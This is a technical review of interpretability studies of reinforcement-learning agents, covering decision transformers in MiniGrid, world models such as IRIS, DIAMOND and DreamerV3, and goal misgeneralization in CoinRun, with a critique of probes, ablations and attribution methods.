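Joseph Bloom (2023), in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, examined the internals of a decision transformer that received MiniGrid's integers. A decision transformer is a network of the type used in language models, trained to predict the actions in recorded games. Besides the observation, it receives a target, which during training is the reward that the recorded player went on to earn. After training, a user can set a high target to get good play or a low one to get bad play. Bloom recorded the games while another agent was learning the task by trial and error, so they included both good and bad play.

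The agent must reach a green goal square while blue balls move at random. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, and walking into a ball or a wall ends the game with a reward of −1. The transformer has a single layer and takes only the current view and the target as input. Bloom removed several nonlinear steps from the usual design, so one can trace much of an input's effect by multiplying and adding.

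Bloom fed the 147 integers straight into the network. The goal is coded as 8 and a ball, which is an obstacle, as 6, so the first layer receives an obstacle as three quarters of a goal, which Bloom realised only later. Early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Bloom fixed this by showing the network the last step of each recorded game more often.

For the square directly in front of the agent, let $o$ be the object number and $c$ the colour number. Their direct contribution to the network's preference for moving forward over turning right is

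$$0.27\,o-0.742\,c$$

| Square ahead | Object number | Colour number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.136 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

This part of the network strongly discourages walking into walls and encourages entering the goal, but has almost no effect on walking into obstacles. This would be hard to guess from the weights alone. Here the weights are also the gradients, so the sensitivity scores are 0.27 for the object and 0.742 for the colour, whatever is on the square. A map of these scores would look the same in front of a wall as in front of the goal. It would also rank colour well above object type, which might suggest that the agent prefers some colours to others.

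The code table suggests a better explanation. Walls are grey, and grey has the highest colour number, 5, so a large negative weight on colour works as a wall detector. The object number alone could not do this, because a single weight on it can only rank the four kinds of square in numerical order (empty, wall, obstacle, goal) or in reverse, and a good policy has to favour empty squares and the goal over walls and obstacles. Colour lets the policy depart from this order, but only because each kind of object always has the same colour in this task.

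Multiplying each weight by its input, as in the table, also means that a red object's colour always contributes zero, however large the weight, because the Farama Foundation's code table uses 0 for red.

A researcher could also test the formula's predictions by changing the colour of the balls. If they were red instead of blue, their contribution would rise from 0.136 to 1.62, which is higher than the goal's. If they were grey, it would fall to −2.09. Other parts of the network also affect the move, so an agent might still avoid a red ball, but the comparison would show how much it relies on colour. Bloom suggested training later agents with varied colours and a moving goal to encourage better abstractions.

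### Codes without a false order

A network with more layers can undo the numbering. For example, three simple units are enough to detect a ball:

$$\max(0,o-5)-2\max(0,o-6)+\max(0,o-7)$$

The ball detector outputs 1 when $o$ is 6 and 0 for every other object number. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer-based model of MiniGrid could not capture how the world changes when given integer codes until the researcher added another hidden layer, which fits the need for a hidden layer to compute such a detector. The detector's gradient is still hard to interpret. It is zero at the goal, even though replacing the goal with a ball would switch the detector on. It is undefined at 6, where the slope changes from 1 to −1.

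One-hot coding removes the numerical order that integer codes impose on objects and colours. Each kind of object and each colour gets its own weight, so "ball ahead" could lower the preference for moving forward while "goal ahead" raises it. A reader would then need only the name of an entry to interpret its weight, although changing single entries could still create invalid inputs.

It would not settle whether the agent avoids walls or the colour grey. In Bloom's task, every wall is grey and nothing else is, so the "wall" and "grey" entries always switch on together. Weights of −3.17 on "wall" and 0 on "grey" would give the same behaviour as 0 and −3.17, or any other pair with the same sum. Only a game with grey balls or differently coloured walls could distinguish the two explanations.

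The choice of categories matters too. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried a one-hot code with a separate entry for every combination of object and colour. This made it much harder for an agent to learn to ignore colour, because a red key and a blue key no longer shared an entry.

Another option is a look-up table that assigns each number a learned vector. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) used one in instruction-following tasks with the same three integers per cell. With the table, agents that learned by imitation, as Bloom's did, often needed fewer examples. On one multi-room task, success after 10,000 demonstrations rose from 76% to 96%, though both versions exceeded 99% after 100,000. Agents that learned from reward showed no clear difference. The numbering seems to hinder learning mainly when data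 are scarce, and good performance does not show that a network's weights are easy to read.

Bloom later wrote in a comment that the analysis gave mostly similar results with a less awkward encoding, though they were a little easier to interpret. So the integer encoding probably explains the odd arithmetic, but not everything the agent learned.

### Removing parts of the network

Bloom removed parts of the transformer one at a time to find out which parts produce which behaviour. The transformer has two attention heads, which move information between the target and the observation, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result. Bloom removed each part by replacing its output with the average output. Setting the output to zero gave similar results.

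| Part removed | Target reward | Behaviour lost |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | −1 | Staying out of the goal when it comes from above |
| Head 1 | 0.9 | Avoiding obstacles |
| Feed-forward part | −1 | Staying out of the goal when it comes from the left |

(Avoiding the goal is correct when the target is −1, because entering it would earn a positive reward.)

These activation interventions show that the behaviour depends on the part being changed, but calling head 0 the "goal-avoidance head" would risk the same mistake as naming a transistor after Donkey Kong. Two different parts keep the agent out of the goal, depending on the direction of approach. This looks more like two responses to particular views than a general rule about goals.

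Bloom therefore traced how head 1 works. When the square ahead is empty, the head takes its information mainly from the target, and a high target raises the agent's preference for moving forward. When something is in the way, the head draws on the observation, and a high object number ahead lowers that preference. A ball counts as 6 and the goal as 8, so the false ordering appears again, and the object number lowers the preference by a third more for the goal than for an obstacle. The direct contributions in the earlier table, 1.42 for the goal and 0.136 for an obstacle, may allow the agent to enter the goal anyway. This would also help explain why early versions avoided the goal.

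Bloom calls this a proof of concept and does not consider it "rigorous evidence". The model is tiny, and Bloom chose its design and training to make it easy to interpret. The analysis relied on examples and linear calculations that could miss exceptions. The arithmetic also covers only one of the 49 cells in view, and many others affect the preference. Walls always adjoin other walls and the goal is always in the corner, so the network has many indirect ways to recognise both.

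A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), tested one explanation more thoroughly. In its task, the agent sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. The correct turn is the XOR of two facts: which object the agent saw at the start and how the two objects at the end are arranged. The scrambled corridor had the same structure, but here both facts have names, so readers can easily see that changing either one should reverse the turn.

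This network learned a vector for each object at each square and added up the vectors of everything in view. The researchers found the direction in which these vectors varied most, using only squares where the first object can appear. The vectors for keys lay on one side and those for balls on the other, whichever square the object was in. If that direction represents "the first object was a key", then adding two balls elsewhere in the first view should make the agent act as if it had seen a ball. Adding them usually produced 80% to 90% of the effect of swapping the object itself.

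The researchers also altered the direction itself, and the agent's preference for left or right changed in much the same way. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was just a reaction to a strange input, since a view with two extra balls never occurs in the game. In one arrangement with a high target, reversing the direction did not reverse the turn, so the network does not compute the XOR perfectly.

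### Two hidden rules

Bloom could trace weights because the network had one layer. In larger networks, the activations are also an opaque encoding. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes the activations of robot policies as vectors in which almost every number is non-zero at almost every step and no number has a meaning a person can name. The paper uses sparse autoencoders to separate these vectors into features.

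Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on an agent whose task they fully understood. In the Game of Hidden Rules, which *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (2023) describes, a player clears a 6 by 6 board by putting pieces into four buckets at the corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece. Tan and colleagues used two rules, and each game followed one of them:

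| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The two rules assign each shape to different buckets, so a player who tries one rule's bucket learns from the response which rule applies. The ideal player has an even chance of getting the first guess wrong and makes no mistakes after that, so over nine pieces it averages about 0.5 ÷ 9, or 0.056, mistakes per piece.

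The agent is a six-layer transformer. It receives the coordinates, shape, colour and size of each piece as separate tokens, along with up to eight earlier attempts and their results. It first learned to imitate a scripted program's moves. By the end of this stage it chose a square with a piece on it 99.97% of the time, but predicted the program's bucket only 57.6% of the time. It then trained on reward for 10,000 games. In the games the researchers show, it tries rule 2 first and switches to rule 1 after a rejection. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative.

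They froze the agent and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations at the points where it chooses a piece and a bucket. With $h$ for an activation vector and $z$ for its features, the training minimises

$$\lVert D(z)-h\rVert^2+\beta\lVert z\rVert_1+0.1\,\lVert G(z)-\ell\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the activations, and the second rewards having few active features. The third, which is less common, rewards features from which a linear function $G$ can predict $\ell$, the agent's output for each action.

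The researchers then compared the features with eight concepts: the four shapes and the four buckets that the agent might choose. For each concept, they selected every feature that was active mainly when the concept was present, meaning at least 80% of the time. Recall is the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one selected feature was active. Group precision is how often the concept was present when at least one selected feature was active.

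| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 78.5% | 72.2% |
| Buckets | 100% | 51.3% |
| All eight | 89.2% | 61.7% |

Group precision can fall below 80% because the features may share their correct activations but not their errors. Suppose two features are each active in ten decisions and right in the same eight. Together they are active in twelve decisions and right in eight, so their precision is 67%. The bucket features never miss a choice, but when one is active, the agent chooses a different bucket almost half the time. A feature that was always active would also have perfect recall, but its precision would be about 25% if the agent used the four buckets equally often.

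The perfect recall for buckets is not very surprising, since the bucket is part of the agent's action and the third term trained the features to predict the action. The shape result is more informative, because the agent outputs a piece's coordinates, not its shape. But the eight concepts do not include colour, which neither rule uses, so the scores do not test whether the agent's features separate the relevant attribute from the irrelevant ones.

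Some features have simple descriptions. One is active at the beginning of a game when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. Tan and colleagues interpret this as the agent testing a hypothesis about the rule. The feature could equally represent "circle to bucket 1" and be active early because the agent usually makes that move early.

They report no intervention on the features, so the matches do not show that the agent uses those features. One could suppress the features that become active after a rejection and check whether the agent goes back to the rejected rule, with an equal-sized change to unrelated features as a control. A separate test could measure how much the agent relies on feedback by switching the hidden rule and replaying the same first move, so that the game updates both the feedback and the board. Changing only "rejected" to "accepted"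 in the agent's history would create an invalid input, because an accepted piece disappears from the board.

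## Agents and world models that use learned codes

The numbers in Bloom's grid world can be looked up in a table, where 6 means a ball, but no such table exists when a network learns the code during training. Learned codes are common in agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next. The agent can practise inside the world model, so it needs much less play in the real environment.

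Whether the code matters for explaining an agent depends on what the agent's policy receives. DreamerV3, a widely used agent, has an encoder that turns each observation into a code $z_t$ and a recurrent network that carries a memory $h_t$ from step to step. *DreamerV3 for Traffic Signal Control* (2025) describes the policy and the value estimate as both using the pair $(h_t,z_t)$. The policy therefore acts on an opaque encoding, not the picture itself. Other agents, including IRIS and DIAMOND, use a world model for training, but their policies receive ordinary images.

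### How IRIS turns a frame into 16 tokens

IRIS, introduced by Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, learns an Atari game from 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play. It averaged 83.7 points in Breakout, where the human reference score is 30.5, and matched the human score of 14.6 in Pong. Its world model works as follows:

1. An encoder receives a colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and turns it into 16 vectors arranged in a 4 by 4 grid.
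2. As in the learned code for MiniGrid, it replaces each vector with the number of the nearest entry in a learned list, here a codebook of 512 vectors. These 16 numbers are the frame's tokens.
3. A transformer receives the tokens of up to 20 frames, along with the actions between them, and predicts the tokens of the next frame. It also predicts the reward and whether the game ends.
4. A decoder turns the predicted tokens back into a picture. The policy chooses an action from this picture, and the transformer predicts the frame after that.

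The transformer predicts the 16 tokens one at a time, and each prediction takes into account the tokens it has already chosen for that frame:

$$p(z_{t+1}\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t})=\prod_{k=1}^{16}p\bigl(z_{t+1}^{k}\mid z_{\le t},a_{\le t},z_{t+1}^{1},\dots,z_{t+1}^{k-1}\bigr)$$

Sixteen tokens with 512 possible values each hold at most 16 × 9 = 144 bits, while the frame takes 98,304 bits at eight bits per number. Most frames of a simple game look alike, so 144 bits are often enough. But in Alien, a more crowded game, the redrawn picture often lacked the player's character or had rewards in the wrong place. With 64 tokens the pictures were right, and the agent's score rose by 36% in Alien and by 432% in BankHeist.

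Even in the real game, each frame passes through the encoder and decoder, and the policy acts on the redrawn picture, never on the tokens. Researchers could make a saliency map of that picture as they would for any other Atari agent. A map of the original frame would be harder to interpret, because a change that leaves all 16 tokens unchanged has no effect on the policy, while a slightly larger change may switch a token and redraw part of the scene.

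### Why "token 7 matters" is not an explanation

If a sensitivity analysis of the transformer finds that token 7 matters, "token 7" could mean entry 7 of the codebook or position 7 in the grid.

Codebook entries are numbered arbitrarily. If someone shuffled the numbers and reordered the network's look-up tables to match, entry 7 would be a different vector, but every prediction would stay the same. To name an entry, a researcher has to find out which situations produce it, and there may be no simple answer. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, converted the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, into eight codes and compared how often each appeared in clips of different human activities. The model used five of the eight. Their frequencies differed significantly between activities, but a code gave at most 0.117 bits of information about the activity, whereas distinguishing two equally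 likely activities takes 1 bit. The same codes appeared in most activities in slightly different proportions, so none could simply be named "grasping". Eight codes are very few, though, and a larger codebook might separate the activities better.

A position in the grid is easier to interpret, since it corresponds roughly to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. But the encoder's attention layers let one part of the picture influence the vectors for other parts, so a token can also depend on pixels outside its square.

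IRIS has a decoder, which makes its code easier to study than most. A researcher can swap one token, redraw the frame and see what changed. If the ball disappears, that token helped to encode the ball in that frame. The same codebook entry may decode to something else when the tokens around it differ. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) describes a successor in which context matters even more, because many of its tokens encode how a frame differs from earlier ones.

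### Removing tokens

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied several of these methods to the world models of IRIS and DIAMOND in Breakout and Pong. DIAMOND produces the next frame by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Its network compresses the image through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, then expands it.

For IRIS, Zhang removed each of the 16 tokens in turn by replacing it with zeros, with an average vector or with a random codebook entry. The effect on the prediction was measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

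$$D(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the transformer's predictions for the next token before and after the change. In Breakout, the token at position 0, in the top left corner, mattered most. Removing it gave a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens. The three replacements gave almost the same ranking of positions, with correlations of at least 0.92.

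Zhang's explanation is that position 0 covers part of the score and the bricks, and that tokens containing objects matter more than others. But the transformer may also rely on position 0 because it is the first token of every frame, whatever it depicts. Training a model that reads the grid in a different order could test this.

The evidence about the ball is even less clear. In Breakout, Zhang reports a correlation of about 0.56 between a token's importance and its distance from the ball. Taken literally, this means that tokens farther from the ball matter more. That would fit the importance of a corner the ball rarely visits, but it would be evidence against the model concentrating on the ball. In Pong, the correlation was about 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

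### What the probes read

Zhang also trained probes on 10,000 frames per game to read positions and scores from the activations, using annotated console memory for the correct answers. Most were linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The measure of success is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat y_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar y$ the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Negative scores are worse than guessing the average. The best layer of each model gave these results in Breakout:

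| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.9994 | 1.0000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.9989 | 0.9998 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score provide very little information about the world models, because a linear probe can read both from the raw pixels almost as well. The untrained network is a poor comparison because it scored below zero even for the paddle, which suggests that it scrambled information that was easy to read from the pixels.

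The pixel probe failed to read the ball's position. Zhang takes this as a sign that the models extract structure that is not readily available in the picture, but the failure may have more to do with the probe. While the ball is in the empty space between the bricks and the paddle, a linear formula could find its column by multiplying each pixel's brightness there by its column number and adding up the results. The pixel probe had 12,288 inputs and only 8,000 training frames in each round of testing, so it could fit those frames almost perfectly and still fail on new ones. Its score of −1.31 looks more like overfitting than missing information. Repeating the test with a stronger penalty on large weights, or with more frames, would show whether the gap is real.

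Most of the information about the ball was already in the encoder's output, before the transformer processed it. A probe on that output gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the best transformer layer raised this by only 0.02. This is not surprising, since an accurate reconstruction of a Breakout frame shows the ball in the right place. Zhang suggests that the encoder handles positions while the transformer handles motion. This is plausible, but the probes used single frames and did not test for speed or direction.

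### Controls for probes

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned to exploit. Hewitt and Liang proposed a remedy for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which it can only learn by itself. The probe's selectivity, as Barez and colleagues define it, is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (Zhang uses "selectivity gap" for something else, the advantage of a nonlinear probe over a linear one.)

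Shuffling all the labels, as Zhang did, is a weak control, because no probe can predict random labels for frames it hasn't seen. A better control keeps a shortcut that the probe might be using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which activations of a language model will help it solve a task when copied into another run. Activations from early in the model's reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early an activation came. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in their main comparison still did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfect is 1.

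The same idea would be useful in Breakout. A good player keeps the paddle close to the ball's column, so a probe could estimate the ball's horizontal position from the paddle's position, which it can read almost perfectly. The paddle is a much poorer guide to the ball's vertical position, which might also be why the vertical position got the lower score. To test whether the probe relies on the paddle, one could shuffle the ball's positions among frames with the same paddle position. Any remaining accuracy would come from the paddle.

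Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with simple baselines. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory in 3D Mazes* (2022) uses a probe to predict the walls of a maze from a world model's memory. A constant guess is right 80.8% of the time in small mazes, so an accuracy of 80% would be no evidence of memory. The paper also compares the models with one that receives only the current image. In large mazes, the models with memory barely did better.

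Low scores can also be misleading. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 in Breakout, but a small neural network reading the same activations scored 0.91. The layer encoded the position in a form that no weighted sum could recover, as with the agent's half of the scrambled corridor.

### Pushing the activations

To test whether IRIS uses what the probes read, Zhang changed the activations of the sixth of its ten transformer layers in Breakout by pushing them along the direction that a probe had found:

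$$h'=h+\alpha\hat w$$

Here $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and α is the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predictions more. The correlation between α and the KL divergence was 0.97 for each of the ball's horizontal position, its vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

The correlation can't support that conclusion by itself, because almost any direction would give a similar one. The divergence is zero without a push and can never be negative, so for small pushes it normally grows with the square of the push:

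$$D(\alpha)\approx c\,\alpha^2$$

Only the constant $c$ depends on the direction. If the pushes are evenly spread between zero and some maximum, the correlation between α and α² is √15/4, or about 0.97, whatever $c$ is. One would therefore expect Zhang's three correlations from any direction that smoothly affects the output, including one unrelated to the ball.

The obvious control is to push equally far in random directions and compare the sizes of the effects, but Zhang describes no such test. At α = 40, the divergence was about 0.033 along the paddle's probe direction and 0.002 along the ball's. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but the paddle also covers more of the screen, so moving it may change more tokens. If random directions typically gave 0.002, the ball's direction would have no more effect than a random one.

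A more direct test would use the decoder. If the direction represents the ball's column, pushing along it should produce a predicted frame in which the ball has moved sideways and little else has changed. The KL divergence measures only how much the prediction changed, so it could be just as high if the ball disappeared or a few bricks came back.

### A simulator is not the player

Even if all these results held up, they would explain the simulator, not the agent's moves. IRIS's transformer does not help choose actions in the real game, so deleting it after training would not change how the agent plays. The agent's policy has its own image-processing layers and its own memory of 512 numbers, and Zhang did not examine either.

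The two can also differ greatly in quality. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, trained five agents and then froze their world models. When they let an unrelated policy play inside the frozen models, balls disappeared or reversed direction for no reason, and in one case the player's paddle vanished. They also trained new policies from scratch inside each frozen model and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21:

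| Agent | What its policy receives | Original policy | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | internal code | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | images | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | internal code | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | tokens | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | internal code | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from a single training run, but the pattern was similar for the four agents tested across 26 Atari games. STORM's new policies, for example, did worse than the originals in all 26.

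Lu and colleagues suggest that a world model only has to be accurate in situations the current policy reaches, because the agent keeps updating it with new experience. To test this, they froze the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, Simulus did not, and the other two gave weaker or mixed results, so this is probably only part of the explanation. In any case, a probe that finds the ball in a world model's activations doesn't show that the model can keep the ball in play, and an agent's skill is not evidence that its world model is sound.

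The agents in Lu's study produced convincing sequences with their own policies, and the faults appeared only when a different policy took over. Micheli and colleagues show a Pong sequence in which IRIS predicts every pixel correctly, but this does not rule out similar faults under another policy. IRIS was not among the five agents, and its simulator may be better.

### Codes that the policy acts on

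DreamerV3's code deserves more attention because the policy does act on it. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on three simple physical tasks, including CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to swing a pole upright. LeWM learns without rewards, then chooses actions by planning with its predictions.

They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states must have different codes, and predicting the next code must give the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding what happened:

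$$\hat f\bigl(r(s),a\bigr)=r\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $r$ turns a state into its code, $f$ is the true change that action $a$ causes, and $\hat f$ is the model's prediction. To measure the second condition, they had the model predict several steps ahead without new observations and computed the R² between the predicted codes and the codes of the actual states.

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 could earn high rewards with poor predictions. On CartPole, TD-MPC2's agreement after ten steps was 97.4% when it received the true physical state but only 29.6% when it received images. Adding the true velocities to the images raised agreement to 80.8% but hardly changed the reward. LeWM predicted well from images, with 96.7% agreement, but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 from the true state. Ten steps last a fraction of a second, and swinging up the pole takes much longer.

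The codes were partly readable. Nonlinear probes usually read positions with 0 to 7% of the error of a probe with shuffled targets. Velocities were harder to read, at 3 to 22%. A single image contains no velocity, and when Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave TD-MPC2 and LeWM only one frame at a time, the velocity error rose to about 130%. This check shows that the probes did not find velocity when the input contained none.

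But probing a code doesn't show whether the model predicts well from it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this with an artificial model that stored the exact physical state and used the true simulator with added noise. The probes scored a perfect 1 at every noise level, while the reward fell as the noise increased. When they first passed the state through a reversible nonlinear function, the linear probe did badly even without noise. No information was missing, and a nonlinear probe still scored 1.

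They also tested whether such scrambling makes learning harder. They passed CartPole's true state through up to three reversible layers before giving it to LeWM, much as the scrambled corridor re-encodes the agent's square. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. An encoding that is hard for people to interpret can therefore also be hard for a network to learn from, even if it preserves all the information. Networks can still learn from many opaque encodings, including images.

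Another way to study DreamerV3 is to search for the parts it needs without first identifying what they represent. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, a 2025 workshop paper by Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda, reports that small subnetworks store the agent's memories and act on them. The smallest subnetwork kept full performance with 0.16% of the original parameters. The researchers then used these subnetworks to edit the agent's behaviour, with an average success rate of 90%.

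This is stronger evidence of use than a probe can give, because changing the network changed the behaviour. But the search looks for any small set of parameters that can do the task, which may not be the set that contributed most in the full network. Applying such a selection to a partly trained agent also improved its play, so the choice of parameters can itself add skill. And finding a subnetwork that preserves a behaviour doesn't show what information it stores. To find out, a researcher could change a single fact in the game, such as where the agent last saw an object, and check whether the subnetwork's activations and the agent's later moves change to match.

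## CoinRun and Pong agents that follow a coinciding cue

Changing a single fact in a game is especially useful when two cues always coincide during training, as walls and the colour grey did in Bloom's grid world. A policy then earns the same reward whichever cue it follows, so the reward does not favour the cue the designers intended.

Déletang and colleagues built a very small example, a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm. They trained agent A only in mazes where a sandy floor meant that the pill was on the left and a grassy floor meant that it was on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations. In mazes like agent A's, both agents went left 99.6% of the time when the pill was on the left. The researchers then set the pill's position independently of the floor and averaged over both kinds of floor $f$:

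$$P(\text{left}\mid do(\text{pill left}))=\sum_f P(\text{left}\mid f,\text{pill left})\,P(f)$$

The "do" means the researchers set the pill's position themselves. An agent that follows only the floor should get about 0.5. Agent A got 0.536 and agent B got 0.996.

Sensitivity scores might well have exposed agent A, since the pill hardly affected it. An agent that responds to both cues is harder to diagnose. Suppose it moves right towards both, and hiding either one weakens its preference for moving right by the same amount, so the cues get equal scores. If the cues are then on opposite sides, the agent could go either way, and the scores don't predict which way, because no test placed one cue on the left. Even unequal scores would predict the choice only if the network combined the cues in the same way when they were apart.

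### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers designed to test how well agents cope with new levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a character that starts at the far left and must get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The software can generate any number of different levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. But the coin is at the far right of every level, so an agent that learns to go right earns as much reward as one that learns to go to the coin.

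In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers intended.

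The paper *CoinRun* (2023) gives figures for a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin moved, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A crude program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, because many coins lie on the way. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent for which the coin was invisible, so the coin may have had a small influence.

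When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues found that agents needed more variation in a maze game. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

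In another maze, the reward was a yellow line. When the researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had always coincided in the reward during training, so only the test could show which one the agent would follow.

A CoinRun agent that ignores the coin might be heading for the wall at the end of the level, or it might just be moving right. Langosco and colleagues found evidence that the policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate had learned to favour a location. A saliency map of the value estimate could therefore highlight something that the policy does not use. If the policy is just to move right, it has no target on the screen for any map to highlight.

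### Attribution to a hidden layer

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues analysed an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. They scored features in a hidden layer instead of pixels. The agent's network had no memory and received one 64-by-64-pixel image at a time. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for delay.

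The researchers used integrated gradients but started partway through the network. Let $A(x)$ be the activations of the third of five convolutional layers for image $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the computation, which turns those activations into a value estimate. The scores are

$$\int_0^1 \nabla F\bigl(\alpha A(x)\bigr)\,d\alpha\;\odot A(x)$$

The attributions add up to the difference between the value estimate and the value the network would compute if all activations in that layer were zero. The layer has 32 numbers for each position in the image, which would be hard to interpret one by one, so the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, which describes a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. They named each pattern after the image patches that activated it most strongly, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" or "enemy moving left". Their display then showed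 whether each object raised or lowered the value estimate.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of it, drifted too far right in mid-air and hit it. In another, the agent pressed down to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was about to land on moved below the edge of the image. The researchers could also use the display to explain some odd value estimates. One estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step when the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

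These are selected examples, so the researchers also tested their labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the pattern for buzzsaws, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which removes the part of every activation vector that points along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

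| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw pattern | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the left-moving enemy pattern | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

This is good evidence that the network uses both patterns for roughly the purposes their names suggest. The edit for left-moving enemies also caused more collisions with right-moving ones, perhaps because enemies can turn round. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the buzzsaw pattern had only about two fifths of that effect, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

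Hilton's team did not make the same edit for the coin, which often appeared as good news in the display. The team that moved the coin later tested Hilton's published network on their altered levels, and the agent again ran past the coin unless it bumped into it. On those levels, the coin generally no longer counted as good news, and no pattern they found there responded to coins in every setting. In one game they plotted from start to finish, the value estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did.

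The original scores may have been correct for the levels they described, where the coin and the wall appeared together. Hilton and colleagues explained how this pairing can make scores ambiguous. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two networks behave the same in training but differ when the wall appears alone. The scores would distinguish these networks, but they can be used to predict what happens after the cues separate only if the detectors still work then, and the coin detector apparently didn't.

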